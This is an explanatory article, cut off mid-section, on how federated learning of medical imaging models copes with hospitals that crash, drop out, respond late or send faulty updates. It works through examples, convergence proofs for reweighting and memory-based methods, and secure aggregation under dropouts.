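# Robustness of distributed medical AI to client device failures and noisy clinical data

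## How hospitals train a shared model, and how it can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with several separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the results of that training to a coordinating computer, which merges them into a single model. In medicine the owners are usually hospitals, and the model might outline tumours on scans or sort photographs of skin lesions. Boutros (2026) explains in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that this approach is useful because, although a disease may have many patients in total, their records are scattered across many health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make it hard to collect them in one place.

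Federated learning was first developed for mobile phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term and proposed a rule for merging participants' models. They noted that a working system would also have to handle participants that never respond or that send corrupted results, but left both problems outside the scope of their work.

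### One round of training

Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data. A client may be a whole hospital or a single device, such as a heart monitor that a patient wears at home. A computer called the server coordinates the training. Clients and the server exchange the model's weights, often millions of numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input.

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round. The server selects clients, which download the current weights and a training program and run the program on their own data. The server collects the results, sometimes dropping the slowest once enough have arrived, and updates the shared model with the combined results. The next round starts from the updated weights, and training continues until the engineer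 in charge stops it.

For the combining step most systems use federated averaging, or FedAvg, the rule of McMahan and colleagues, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still list as the most common choice:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Each client $k$ of $K$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and sends back weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$ in round $t$. The new shared weights $w_{t+1}$ are the average of these, where each client counts in proportion to its share of the examples, $\frac{n_k}{n}$, so a hospital with twice as many scans counts twice as much. Training aims to minimize $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, which uses the same shares, where $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on client $k$'s examples.

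Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a usable one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the networks had started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore sends out a common starting point in every round.

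Take three hospitals with 1,000, 500 and 500 scans, and follow a single weight through one round.

| Hospital | Scans | Value sent back | Share, all present | Share, A missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 500 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 500 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New shared value | | | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With everyone present, the new value is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.55. If A's result never arrives, the server can simply average whatever it did receive. The total $n$ falls to 1,000, B and C count for half each, and the value comes out at 0.30. (The server does have to recompute the total. If it went on dividing by 2,000, the shares would add up to only one half and the weight would shrink to 0.15, lower than any hospital's own value.)

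The goal of the round has changed, even if no error message appears. The server is now reducing the average error on the patients of B and C, and A's patients influence the model only through the starting weights, which carry over from earlier rounds. Losing A's contribution matters little if its scans resemble those of B and C, but it may matter a good deal if A is the only hospital that treats children.

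In a variant called federated distillation, the clients send predictions instead of weights. Each client applies its locally trained model to the same set of non-private examples, the proxy dataset, and the server trains its own model to match the averaged predictions. A faulty client can therefore influence the shared model only through its predictions on the proxy dataset. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, write both methods as one algorithm, varying only what the clients send and how the server uses it.

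### A few hospitals or a million devices

How much one client's absence matters depends on how many clients there are. In cross-silo federations, the clients are institutions with a lot of data each; in cross-device federations, they are phones, wearables and other small machines. Avent and colleagues put the typical size at 2 to 100 clients for cross-silo federations and up to ten billion for cross-device ones. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) also give a cross-silo figure of fewer than a hundred organisations in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes cross-silo federations as having as few as two clients, but more usually dozens or hundreds.

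Medical federations are at the bottom of that range, at least in the data used to study them. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that each of the seven healthcare datasets in FLamby, a standard benchmark whose data is naturally divided by site, has between two and six institutions. The institutions also hold very unequal amounts of data. In FLamby's skin-lesion dataset, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%, so hospital A in the table above is a realistic example.

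Designers of cross-device systems expect some devices to fail. In their survey, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices as the usual number for one round and expect 5% or more of them to drop out, because a battery runs low or a phone leaves the wi-fi. The server draws a fresh sample for the next round and will probably never select the same device again. By contrast, they assume that almost all institutions are available almost all the time and can take part in every round. Much of the theory for small federations relies on this assumption about hospital computing departments.

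### Crashes, lost connections, late answers and wrong answers

*Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026) lists four kinds of client failure, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

A crash stops the client's work. For example, the training computer in a radiology department might run out of memory or restart overnight to install an update. If a software bug caused the crash, the client may crash again soon after it restarts.

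When a connection fails, the client keeps working but cannot reach the server. For example, after a hospital changes its firewall rules, its training program might finish local training as usual but be unable to send anything out. Reliable communication software can bridge a short interruption, but in a longer one the federation loses several rounds of the client's results. The server cannot tell a long interruption from a crash, and Stricker and colleagues treat both as a missing participant.

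A straggler is a client that takes longer than the rest to return its result. In a hospital federation, the straggler may well be the largest site, since more scans take longer to train on. The server can wait for every client, which delays training, or enforce a deadline and treat the straggler as missing. It can also mix in the late result when it arrives, but by then the shared model has changed, and the result was computed from an older version. The staleness of a result is the number of updates the server has made since it sent the client that version.

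A client can send a wrong update on time and in the right format. Engineers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything at all, a term from distributed computing that doesn't imply malice. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, list software and hardware bugs among the causes, alongside deliberate attacks. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *ASMR*, distinguish malicious clients from unreliable ones, which suffer from broken devices, transmission errors or faulty image acquisition. For example, a hospital's export script might invert the brightness of every scan, so that bone comes out black. The hospital would then train on the inverted images and send back weights that look like any others. Avent and colleagues name pixel inversion as a bug that the server cannot detect directly, because it never sees the images. They expect such accidental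 failures to be generally less damaging than attacks, but more common.

FedAvg has no protection against wrong values from a client. If hospital C, the smallest contributor in the table, sends 20 instead of 0.20 because of a scaling bug, the shared value jumps from 0.55 to 5.5. A missing client can only shift the average towards the remaining results, but a client that sends a wrong value can move it anywhere. One defence is robust aggregation, which limits the influence of a minority of bad contributions, for example by taking the median of the three values.

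Each of these failures may be temporary or permanent. A hospital that misses two rounds can contribute its data again when it returns, but if it leaves for good, the model may gradually lose what it learned from those data as training continues on the other hospitals' data. A cross-device system can replace a lost phone with another phone. Stricker and colleagues argue that a cross-silo federation cannot replace a lost institution this way, because it has so few and each is likely to hold data that no other has. A permanent loss can look temporary for a long time because the server cannot detect whether a hospital that has stopped responding is about to reconnect.

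### Bad data and unusual data

A client that works correctly can still train on noisy data. Image noise is any degradation of the image itself, such as grain from a weak sensor, blur or the patient's movement. On the microscope slides that Konstantin and colleagues use, it includes spots of grease and blood cells covering the tissue. Label noise is an error in what the hospital has recorded about the image, such as a wrong diagnosis or a radiologist's outline that misses part of a tumour. These errors can be scattered, as when a tired clinician makes occasional mistakes, or systematic, as when one hospital's diagnosis codes consistently map to the wrong categories.

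*Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (2025) describes a federation that trains a model to reconstruct normal endoscope images and flag whatever it reconstructs poorly. A client whose camera is permanently blurry trains a model that reconstructs blur well. FedAvg averages that model into the shared one, which then becomes worse at recognising blur as a defect.

Data also differ between hospitals that have no faults. Statisticians call data non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed") when the distribution varies from client to client. Avent and colleagues classify the ways this happens, and each has a medical equivalent. Images may differ because sites use different makes of scanner. The mix of diagnoses may differ because a cancer centre sees more cancer. The same disease may look different in different populations, and two departments may follow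 different conventions for labelling the same appearance. The amount of data also varies. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* simulated its hospitals by dividing up a single dataset, and acknowledges that this could not fully reproduce the differences between real sites in ultrasound frequency, gain, resolution, patient age and readers' habits.

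Noise in a hospital's data is hard to distinguish from legitimate differences between hospitals, because telling them apart requires information about the hospital that the data do not contain. A blurry camera and an unfamiliar scanner both change the distribution of the images. Similarly, a systematic coding error and a different diagnostic convention both change how images are labeled.

The server can't always tell from a hospital's weights alone whether to keep them. Suppose hospital C sends weights far from everyone else's because its scanner produces dark, low-contrast images. If the scanner is old and C's doctors will go on using it for years, the shared model should learn to read such images, so the server should keep C's weights. If C has the same scanner as A and B, but a detector has lost its calibration and a technician will repair it next week, the server should probably discard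 them. The images are the same in both cases, so the server receives the same weights.

This confusion matters in practice because robust aggregation reduces the influence of unusual updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that the server can mistake a correct result from an honest client with outlying data for an incorrect one. *OmniMed-FL* (2026) warns that a robust rule may discard the real signal of a rare disease when diagnoses are very unevenly spread, though its experiments did not include faulty clients to test this. Malkani measured each hospital's influence in a four-hospital heart-disease dataset, where the Swiss site, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates. In runs where every hospital was honest, the unweighted robust rules gave the Swiss site only 0.49 to 0.66 of its nominal influence.

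*Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025) observes that a malfunctioning client's model generally fits no hospital's data, whereas an honest but unusual client's model at least fits its own. Testing each client's model on data from several sites is therefore a partial solution. It would expose a client that sends random weights, which is one of the malfunctions the paper simulates, but would probably miss the uncalibrated detector, since a model trained on dark images performs well on dark images. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, prevents the server from comparing clients at all.

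Allouah and colleagues base a proof on the same ambiguity, which a small example with squared errors illustrates. Three hospitals hold equal amounts of data, and exactly one of them is faulty. A and B report that the best value for some weight is 0, and C reports 4. If C is faulty, the best value for the honest pair is 0. If A is faulty and its wrong answer happens to match B's, the best compromise between B and C is 2. The server receives identical messages in both cases and has to pick one number. The safest choice is 1, which is off by 1 either way. If C had reported 40, the unavoidable error would have been 10. No rule can do better, so there can be no meaningful guarantee against faulty clients without some limit on how much the honest ones differ.

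### What to ask of a guarantee

A resilience guarantee is a proved bound on the harm that a stated class of failures can do under stated assumptions. To interpret one, a reader needs to know which failures it covers, which quantity it bounds, and what it assumes.

The definition that Allouah and colleagues use shows how much hangs on the answers. They call a training method $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient if, despite $f$ Byzantine clients whose identity the server does not know, it produces a model $\hat{\theta}$ with

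$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat{\theta}) - \mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the model's average training error over the honest clients, and $\mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}}$ is the lowest average training error any model could reach on those clients.

The guarantee holds whatever the $f$ faulty clients do, but it is relative to the best model for the clients that remain honest. If hospital A becomes faulty, the result is compared with the best model for B and C, so the guarantee doesn't cover the harm of losing A's 1,000 scans. Malkani therefore also runs each federation without the faulty hospital, to separate this harm from the harm the hospital causes by taking part.

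The theory bounds an average of training errors, which can be small even when the model performs badly at one hospital. Clinicians would rather know how many tumours the model misses, or its Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted and a reference outline from 0 to 1. The guarantee is even weaker for neural networks because their error has many dips and plateaus. The proofs show only that training ends near a point where small changes to the weights no longer help much.

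The definition assumes that fewer than half the clients are faulty. A federation of two hospitals therefore gets no protection, and a federation of three or four can tolerate at most one faulty member. The definition also counts clients and assumes that each has the same amount of data, which fits poorly when one hospital holds half the scans. Finally, the differences between honest clients must stay within a limit, for the reason shown in the three-hospital example. Whether a particular group of hospitals meets that limit is an empirical question, and the server could check it directly only if it knew which clients were honest.

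A method can score well on a test without having any guarantee. The score shows how one model did on one set of images after one pattern of failures, and the model might have done badly under another. A guarantee covers every pattern within its terms, including the worst, but it can be too loose to be useful. Allouah and colleagues found that under an older and stricter assumption about how clients differ, the limit could be so large that the resulting bound was uninformative.

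The scores mostly come from simulations. An October 2026 review, *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, covered 68 studies. Half of them split datasets artificially among simulated clients, 32 simulated a federation with data divided by real site, and only six actually trained across institutions. Twelve tested the model on outside data. A simulation that trains its clients one after another on a single machine, as *OmniMed-FL* did, has no slow connections or dropouts unless researchers program them in.

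Robustness during training, which concerns how failing clients affect the model's weights, is also distinct from robustness of the finished model, which concerns how it handles poor inputs such as a blurred scan. Neither guarantees the other, so a federation could keep training through every crash and still produce a model that fails on blurred images. Avent and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a deployed model, and add that an attacker could corrupt training to plant a weakness for later. The blurry endoscope plants such a weakness by accident during training, and the damage appears in use, when the model classifies a blurred image as normal.

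## Proofs about missing participants

When a hospital's computer crashes or loses its connection, the server receives nothing from it. Most of the theory on this kind of failure is made up of convergence proofs. These show that a training method approaches some target as training continues, and they give an upper limit on its distance from that target after a given number of steps. A method can converge quickly to the wrong model, so the target needs checking as well as the speed.

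The methods in these proofs all use the gradient, which is the slope of the error at the current weights. Each client computes the gradient on its own data and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, with the learning rate setting the size of the change. The strongest proofs require the error to be shaped like a single bowl, curving upwards everywhere at some minimum rate $\mu$ (strongly convex), with a slope that never changes faster than some maximum rate $L$ (smooth). Logistic regression, a simple way to classify patients from a list of measurements, meets both conditions if training includes a penalty on large weights. For such models a proof can bound the gap between the model's error and the lowest possible error, whereas for neural networks the proofs bound only the size of the gradient.

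### Clients chosen at random

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved how fast FedAvg converges when data differ between clients and only some clients take part in each round. Each participating client takes $E$ training steps, the server averages the results of $K$ clients, and this repeats until $T$ steps have passed. If the server draws the $K$ clients by lot, with chances proportional to their data, then

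$$\text{expected gap after } T \text{ steps} \;\le\; \frac{L}{T+\gamma-1}\left(\frac{\gamma D^2}{2} + \frac{2(B+C)}{\mu^2}\right)$$

The gap is the model's average error minus the lowest possible average error. On the right, $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and $\gamma$ is the larger of $8L/\mu$ and $E$. Only $T$ grows during training, so in a long run, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound, which is what a rate of $O(1/T)$ means.

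The constants show what slows training down:

$$B = \sum_k \left(\tfrac{n_k}{n}\right)^2 \sigma_k^2 + 6L\Gamma + 8(E-1)^2G^2, \qquad C = \frac{4E^2G^2}{K}$$

Clients usually compute gradients on small random batches of their data, and $\sigma_k^2$ bounds the resulting noise. $G$ bounds the size of the gradients. $\Gamma$ measures how much the hospitals differ. It is the lowest average error of one shared model minus the average error when each hospital has its own best model. $C$ accounts for the error added by averaging only $K$ clients. In a second version of the theorem, the server draws $K$ of $N$ equally large clients without repeats, and $C$ is multiplied by $(N-K)/(N-1)$, which is zero when all clients take part.

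The theorem also requires a learning rate that falls during training. Over several local steps, each hospital's model drifts towards the one that best fits its own data. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which FedAvg with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ stops at least on the order of $\eta(E-1)$ away from the best weights.

All this assumes that the server selects clients at random and that every selected client responds. Over many rounds, each hospital then has the influence its data warrant, with only random variation from round to round. But some hospitals fail more often than others, at rates unknown to the server, and these rates may be related to the data. For example, a small rural clinic might have both unusual patients and a poor connection.

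Li and colleagues motivate partial participation with a server that stops waiting once $K$ clients have responded. Their theorem applies to that server only if the fastest $K$ clients are a random sample, which is unlikely if the same hospital is always slow. The server could instead choose clients at random and wait for them. This keeps the average unbiased, but a hospital that is present in one round out of ten would delay training by ten rounds on average each time it was chosen.

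### Two hospitals with uneven availability

Suppose hospitals A and B hold equal amounts of data, and the model has a single parameter $x$. The model's error is $x^2/2$ on A's patients and $(x-10)^2/2$ on B's, so the best value is 0 for A, 10 for B, and 5 for the two combined. A is present in each round with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3, independently. Each hospital that is present computes one gradient, and the server uses their average to take a gradient descent step. The gradients are $x$ for A and $x - 10$ for B, so each step moves $x$ towards the average of the present hospitals' best values.

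| Present | Probability | Step leads towards | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 5 | 1.35 |
| Only A | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | no step | none |

The model stops moving on average where these pulls cancel:

$$0.27(x-5) + 0.63x + 0.03(x-10) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1.65}{0.93} \approx 1.77$$

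More rounds do not help, and a smaller learning rate only makes the model fluctuate less around 1.77. At this value the error is 33.8 for B's patients and 1.6 for A's, compared with 12.5 for both at the fair compromise. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same bias with two clients whose best values are 0 and 100.

*Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (Ying, Li and Yang, 2025) gives the general formula for a client's real influence. It is the expected value of 1/(number of clients present), counting rounds without the client as zero. This is 0.03 + 0.27/2 = 0.165 for B and 0.63 + 0.27/2 = 0.765 for A. B therefore has 18% of the total influence (0.165/0.93), although it holds half the data.

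The repair is to give rare visitors more weight. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, prove that if client $n$ is present with probability $p_n$ and the server multiplies its updates by a constant $\omega_n$, FedAvg minimizes the sum of the clients' errors with weights proportional to $\omega_n p_n$. Setting $\omega_n = 1/p_n$ cancels the effect of availability. A's updates then count 1.11 times and B's 3.33 times, and the expected step is

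$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.9 \cdot \tfrac{x}{0.9} + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac{x-10}{0.3}\right] = x - 5$$

which is zero at $x = 5$, as it should be.

The result depends on the server dividing by two in every round, even when only one hospital is present. If it divides by the number present, as a baseline in the appendix of Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability*, does, the model settles at 3.93. This happens because A is present in 90% of B's appearances, so the server halves B's update in those rounds, but it halves A's update in only 30% of A's appearances. Dividing by two without any reweighting gives 2.5.

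Reweighting makes training less steady. Starting from $x = 5$ with a learning rate of 0.1, a round with only A moves the model to 4.72, a round with both moves it to 5.56, and a round with only B moves it to 5.83. The updates are correct on average, but the model converges only if the learning rate shrinks.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. In Wang and Ji's method, FedAU, each client counts the rounds from one appearance to the next and uses the average count as its weight. A hospital that is present in 30% of rounds has an average interval of 3.33 rounds, which is the weight it needs. One very long absence could distort the estimate, so FedAU cuts intervals off at a maximum length (50 rounds in the main experiments).

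The proof for FedAU assumes that each client's probability of participating stays constant and that its absences are independent of one another and of other clients' absences. It also requires either that the weights stay within about 11% of the ideal ones or that the size of the overall gradient is bounded. The 11% condition is hard to meet in a short training run. Over 100 rounds, a hospital with a participation probability of 0.3 takes part 30 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If it takes part 25 times, its estimated weight is about 4, which is 20% too high.

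### Reusing a hospital's last update

Gu and colleagues avoid probabilities. In their method, MIFA (memory-augmented impatient federated averaging), the server keeps the latest update from every client. In each round it replaces the stored updates of the clients that are present and then averages all the stored updates, so an absent hospital's latest update still has its usual weight.

In the same two-hospital example, suppose the model starts at $x = 4$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and both hospitals are present. The stored gradients are 4 and −6, their average is −1, and the model moves to 4.1. In the next round B is missing. A's gradient is now 4.1 and B's stored gradient is still −6, so the average is −0.95 and the model moves to about 4.2. If the server had averaged only over the hospitals present, the model would have moved back to 3.69. Once both hospitals have reported with the model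 at 5, the stored gradients are 5 and −5, which cancel, so the model stays at 5 whichever hospitals are absent.

The proof makes no assumption about why clients are absent or whether their absences are related, but it requires every client to respond in the first round, since the server otherwise has nothing to store. For strongly convex errors, an absence at round $t$ can last at most $t_0 + t/b$ rounds, where $t_0$ is a constant and $b = 40(L/\mu)^{1.5}$. In the two-hospital example, $b$ is 40, so at round 400 a hospital can have been absent for at most $t_0 + 10$ rounds. For the error to reach zero, the longest absence must also grow more slowly than the total number of rounds.

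The conditions are stricter for neural networks. Every absence must have a fixed maximum length, the gradient noise must have an absolute limit, and the curvature of the error must not change abruptly. Gu and colleagues call these assumptions strong and leave open whether weaker ones would be enough.

MIFA's advantage is speed. In the strongly convex case, the leading term of its error bound grows with the average number of rounds since clients last responded, and Gu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. They compare MIFA with a server that samples clients at random and waits for them. If each client appears independently with probability $p$ in each round, MIFA needs a number of rounds proportional to the average of $1/p$ over all clients, while the waiting server needs a number proportional to $1/p$ for the least available client. With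 nine hospitals present 90% of the time and one present 10% of the time, $1/p$ averages 2 over all hospitals and is 10 for the least available one.

Old updates are a more serious weakness of MIFA than its memory use, which is the usual objection. In a simulation by Wang and Ji with clients that came and went in cycles, MIFA classified 77.4% of test photographs of house numbers correctly and FedAU 88.8%. Wang and Ji attribute MIFA's slower progress to outdated updates. On memory, *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), a review, notes that very small devices may have no room to store an update of a large model. This is hardly a problem for a hospital federation, since ten updates of a model with 100 million weights take up about 4 gigabytes.

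### Outages that last, and availability that changes

Hospital outages tend to last. If a firewall change cuts a hospital off in one round, the hospital will probably still be offline in the next, so its absences are not independent from round to round. Outages can also hit several hospitals at once, for example if they use the same cloud provider.

Wang and Ji (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation*, had earlier derived a bound for any pattern of absences. Their server adds up the updates from $P$ rounds and then multiplies the total by a constant, usually greater than one. The model thus takes small steps while different groups of clients contribute and a large one after the whole cycle. The error bound contains a term $\tilde{\delta}^2(P)$, which must satisfy

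$$\left\| \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t}\sum_{n} q_t^n \big(\nabla F_n(x) - \nabla f(x)\big)\right\|^2 \le \tilde{\delta}^2(P)$$

where the first sum runs over the $P$ rounds, $q_t^n$ is client $n$'s weight in round $t$, $\nabla F_n$ is its gradient, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the average error over all clients. The term measures how lopsided the contributions still are after $P$ rounds.

It vanishes if all clients have the same total weight in every block of $P$ rounds, as they would if hospitals took turns on a fixed rota. It also shrinks towards zero as $P$ grows if absences are random but equally common at every client. This holds even when outages come in runs, provided that a client's availability eventually stops depending on its past availability.

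Hospitals A and B do not qualify. If the server skips the rounds in which neither appears, A's average weight is 0.823 and B's is 0.177. Their gradients differ from the overall gradient by 5 and −5, so the imbalance is 5 × 0.823 − 5 × 0.177 = 3.23, which is the distance from 1.77 to 5. A larger $P$ does not reduce this imbalance. The bound holds for arbitrary participation, but only guarantees that the error disappears if participation is balanced in the long run.

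More recent theorems drop the requirement of balance. In FOCUS, each client stores the gradient it last reported and sends only the change since then. The server adds these changes to a running total, which always equals the sum of all clients' most recently reported gradients. FOCUS resembles MIFA, but with the memory moved to the clients. Ying and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex errors, an upper bound on the distance to the best model shrinks by a constant factor every round. This holds with a fixed learning rate, however much the hospitals differ. The proof requires each client to have a constant, non-zero chance of taking part, and its main version uses gradients computed on all of a client's data.

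Clients that rarely participate still slow FOCUS down. One of the upper limits on its learning rate is proportional to $q_{\min}^{3/2}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the influence of the least available client, so a tenfold drop in that influence lowers the limit by a factor of about 32. The proof also excludes outages in which missing one round makes a client more likely to miss the next. Ying and colleagues expect the result to hold for such outages, but have not proved it.

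Xiang and colleagues allow each client's chance of taking part to change over time. In their method, FedSWE, a returning client multiplies its update by the number of rounds since it last took part. A hospital present in rounds 1, 2 and 6 uses the factors 1, 1 and 4, which add up to six, the same total as for a hospital present in all six rounds. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, proved convergence for a similar method if every client's chance of taking part stays above some minimum in every round. The 2026 theorem for FedSWE requires only that the average chance over a window of $P$ rounds stays above a minimum $\delta$, so a hospital may be offline every night.

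The weaker condition required a change to the method. Suppose half the hospitals are present only in even rounds and the other half only in odd rounds. In the earlier method, each client continues from the model it last received, so the two groups never exchange information and the output alternates between two models. FedSWE's server therefore includes $k$ copies of its previous model in every average, which passes information between the groups.

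However, the resulting bound is very loose. For windows longer than one round, one of the error terms contains the factor $1/(1-\rho_k)^2$, where $\rho_k$ measures how slowly information spreads between clients. With ten hospitals, $k = 10$, $P = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the proved limit on $\rho_k$ allows this factor to be as large as $7 \times 10^{18}$. The term is divided by the number of rounds, but no hospital could run enough rounds to make it small. Xiang and colleagues treat the limit as a worst case and leave open whether it can be improved. In their simulations, 100 clients trained successfully within 10,000 to 20,000 rounds.

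The theorem for FedSWE also assumes independent absences. Its simulations suggest that the method helps when absences are correlated, but the proof does not cover that case. According to Xiang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove a result for correlated and uneven participation, but it requires stable probabilities over the window they study. MIFA's theorem fits hospital outages best because it allows absences to be correlated, uneven and changing at the same time. Its weakness is that, for neural networks, a hospital would have to promise in advance that no outage will exceed a certain length.

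### Stand-ins and permanent losses

When a client fails, the server can also substitute the update of a client with similar data. Stricker and colleagues describe a method by Wang and Xu that does this by comparing clients' data distributions, but consider it difficult in a federation with few participants and very different data.

If a third hospital, C, joins with a best value of 9, the best shared value becomes 19/3, or about 6.33. If B then drops out and C stands in for it, the model moves toward (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6, rather than the 4.5 it would move toward without a stand-in. With only A and B in the federation, A would have to stand in for B, and the model would move toward 0, just as if the server had ignored B's absence. The size of the error depends on how much the stand-in's gradient differs from the missing one, which the server cannot measure while the hospital is away.

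A permanent loss is even harder to handle. Suppose B leaves before sending anything. Its best value could be 10 or −10, which would make the best shared value 5 or −5 respectively. The server receives the same messages from A in both cases, so an averaging rule will produce the same model in both, whatever weights it uses. That model is off by at least 5 in one of the two cases.

If B took part before leaving, the server has its old updates, but these describe B's data only at the weights the model had then. FedAvg gradually overwrites their effect on the model. If $x$ is 5 when B leaves, A is always present and the learning rate is 0.1, then $x$ falls to 1.74 after ten rounds and to 0.61 after twenty.

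MIFA can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose training starts at $x = 0$, and B responds in the first round and never again. The server stores B's gradient of −10 and keeps using it. A's gradient is $x$, so the two cancel only at $x = 10$. The model therefore ends up at the best value for B, the hospital that left, which is the worst compromise for A, the hospital that stayed.

The proofs exclude such cases through their assumptions. The weight $1/p$ is undefined when $p$ is zero, FOCUS requires a non-zero chance of participation, FedSWE requires a minimum average chance in every window, and MIFA's theorem requires the longest absence to grow more slowly than the number of training rounds. Wang and Ji also cite a lower bound by Yang and colleagues (2022), under which no algorithm can converge to the best model for all clients without additional information if each client takes part only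 once. *Towards Flexible Device Participation in Federated Learning* (2020) considers arrivals and departures, but according to Gu and colleagues its algorithm diverges if at least one device is inactive in every round.

If a hospital drops out permanently, a guarantee can cover only the best model for the hospitals that remain. Someone has to decide when to stop waiting for the absent hospital and make that model the new target.

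### Secure aggregation when hospitals drop out

Under secure aggregation, a missing hospital can prevent the server from computing any average. Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) designed the standard protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A's update is 2, client B's is 3 and the mask is 37, A sends 39 and B sends −34. The server cannot recover either update, but the two values it receives still add up to 5. If B drops out before sending, the server receives only 39 and cannot remove the mask.

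The protocol prepares for dropouts with secret sharing. Before anyone sends an update, each client splits the key that generates its masks into shares and gives one to every client. With ten hospitals and a threshold of seven, the key is one point on a random curve, a polynomial of degree six, and the shares are other points on it. Any seven shares determine the curve and therefore the key, but six reveal nothing about the key. If a hospital drops out, the others send the server their shares of its key, and the server reconstructs the leftover masks and subtracts them.

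If hospital A's update arrives after the server has reconstructed A's masks, the server could strip them off and read the update. To prevent this, each hospital adds another mask of its own and shares the key to that mask as well. The others then release only the key to the paired masks for a hospital that dropped out, and only the key to its own mask for a hospital whose update arrived in time.

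The outcome for ten hospitals depends on how many are left at the end to release shares:

| Failure | Updates received | Hospitals left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vanish before sending | 7 | 7 | Sum of seven updates |
| Four vanish before sending | 6 | 6 | Server aborts the round |
| Three vanish after sending | 10 | 7 | Sum of all ten updates |
| Four vanish after sending | 10 | 6 | Server aborts the round |

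In the last case, the server holds all ten masked updates but cannot use them. If each hospital independently stays online for a whole round with probability 0.9, 1.3% of rounds end this way. If the probability is 0.7, 35% do. A single fault that takes four hospitals offline stops training until one of them returns.

Lowering the threshold would prevent many of these aborts but weaken the privacy protection. With a threshold of five, a dishonest server could tell five hospitals that A has dropped out and the other five that A's update has arrived. The first group would release the key to A's paired masks and the second the key to A's own mask, so the server could read A's update. With a threshold of seven, at least four hospitals would have to be in both groups and release both keys for A, which an honest hospital never does for any client.

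Later protocols mainly reduce overhead. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) let each client exchange masks with a small group of others instead of all of them. In LightSecAgg, by So and colleagues (2022), the surviving clients help the server remove all the remaining masks in one step, without reconstructing each missing client's masks separately. Both protocols still tolerate only a limited number of dropouts.

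Only some of the corrections for uneven availability work under secure aggregation. Wang and Ji point out that a FedAU client can multiply its update by its own weight before masking it, because the server needs only the sum. Basic MIFA requires the server to store individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Gu and colleagues also describe a version in which each client stores its own last update and sends only the difference between that and its new one. This version should be compatible, because the server needs only the sum of the differences.

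Secure aggregation guarantees that the server obtains either the correct sum of the updates that arrived in time or no sum at all. It does not guarantee that the model is accurate. If B's absences pull the shared model to 1.77, adding up every round correctly does not prevent this.

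## Proofs about late updates

A server can wait for slow hospitals, cut them off at a deadline or use their results as they arrive. If their data differ from the fast hospitals' data, each option leads to a different model.

In the earlier example, the best values of $x$ for hospitals A and B are 0 and 10, and the best shared value is 5. Both hospitals are now always online, but A needs one hour to compute a result and B needs four. If the server waits for both, $x$ settles at 5, but it changes only once every four hours and A's computer is idle for three of them. If the server closes each round after an hour, B never finishes in time, and $x$ settles at 0, as if B had dropped out for good.

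### Accepting unfinished work

FedProx, a method by Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, keeps the deadline but uses whatever the slow clients have finished. A round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current weights $w^t$ to the selected clients.
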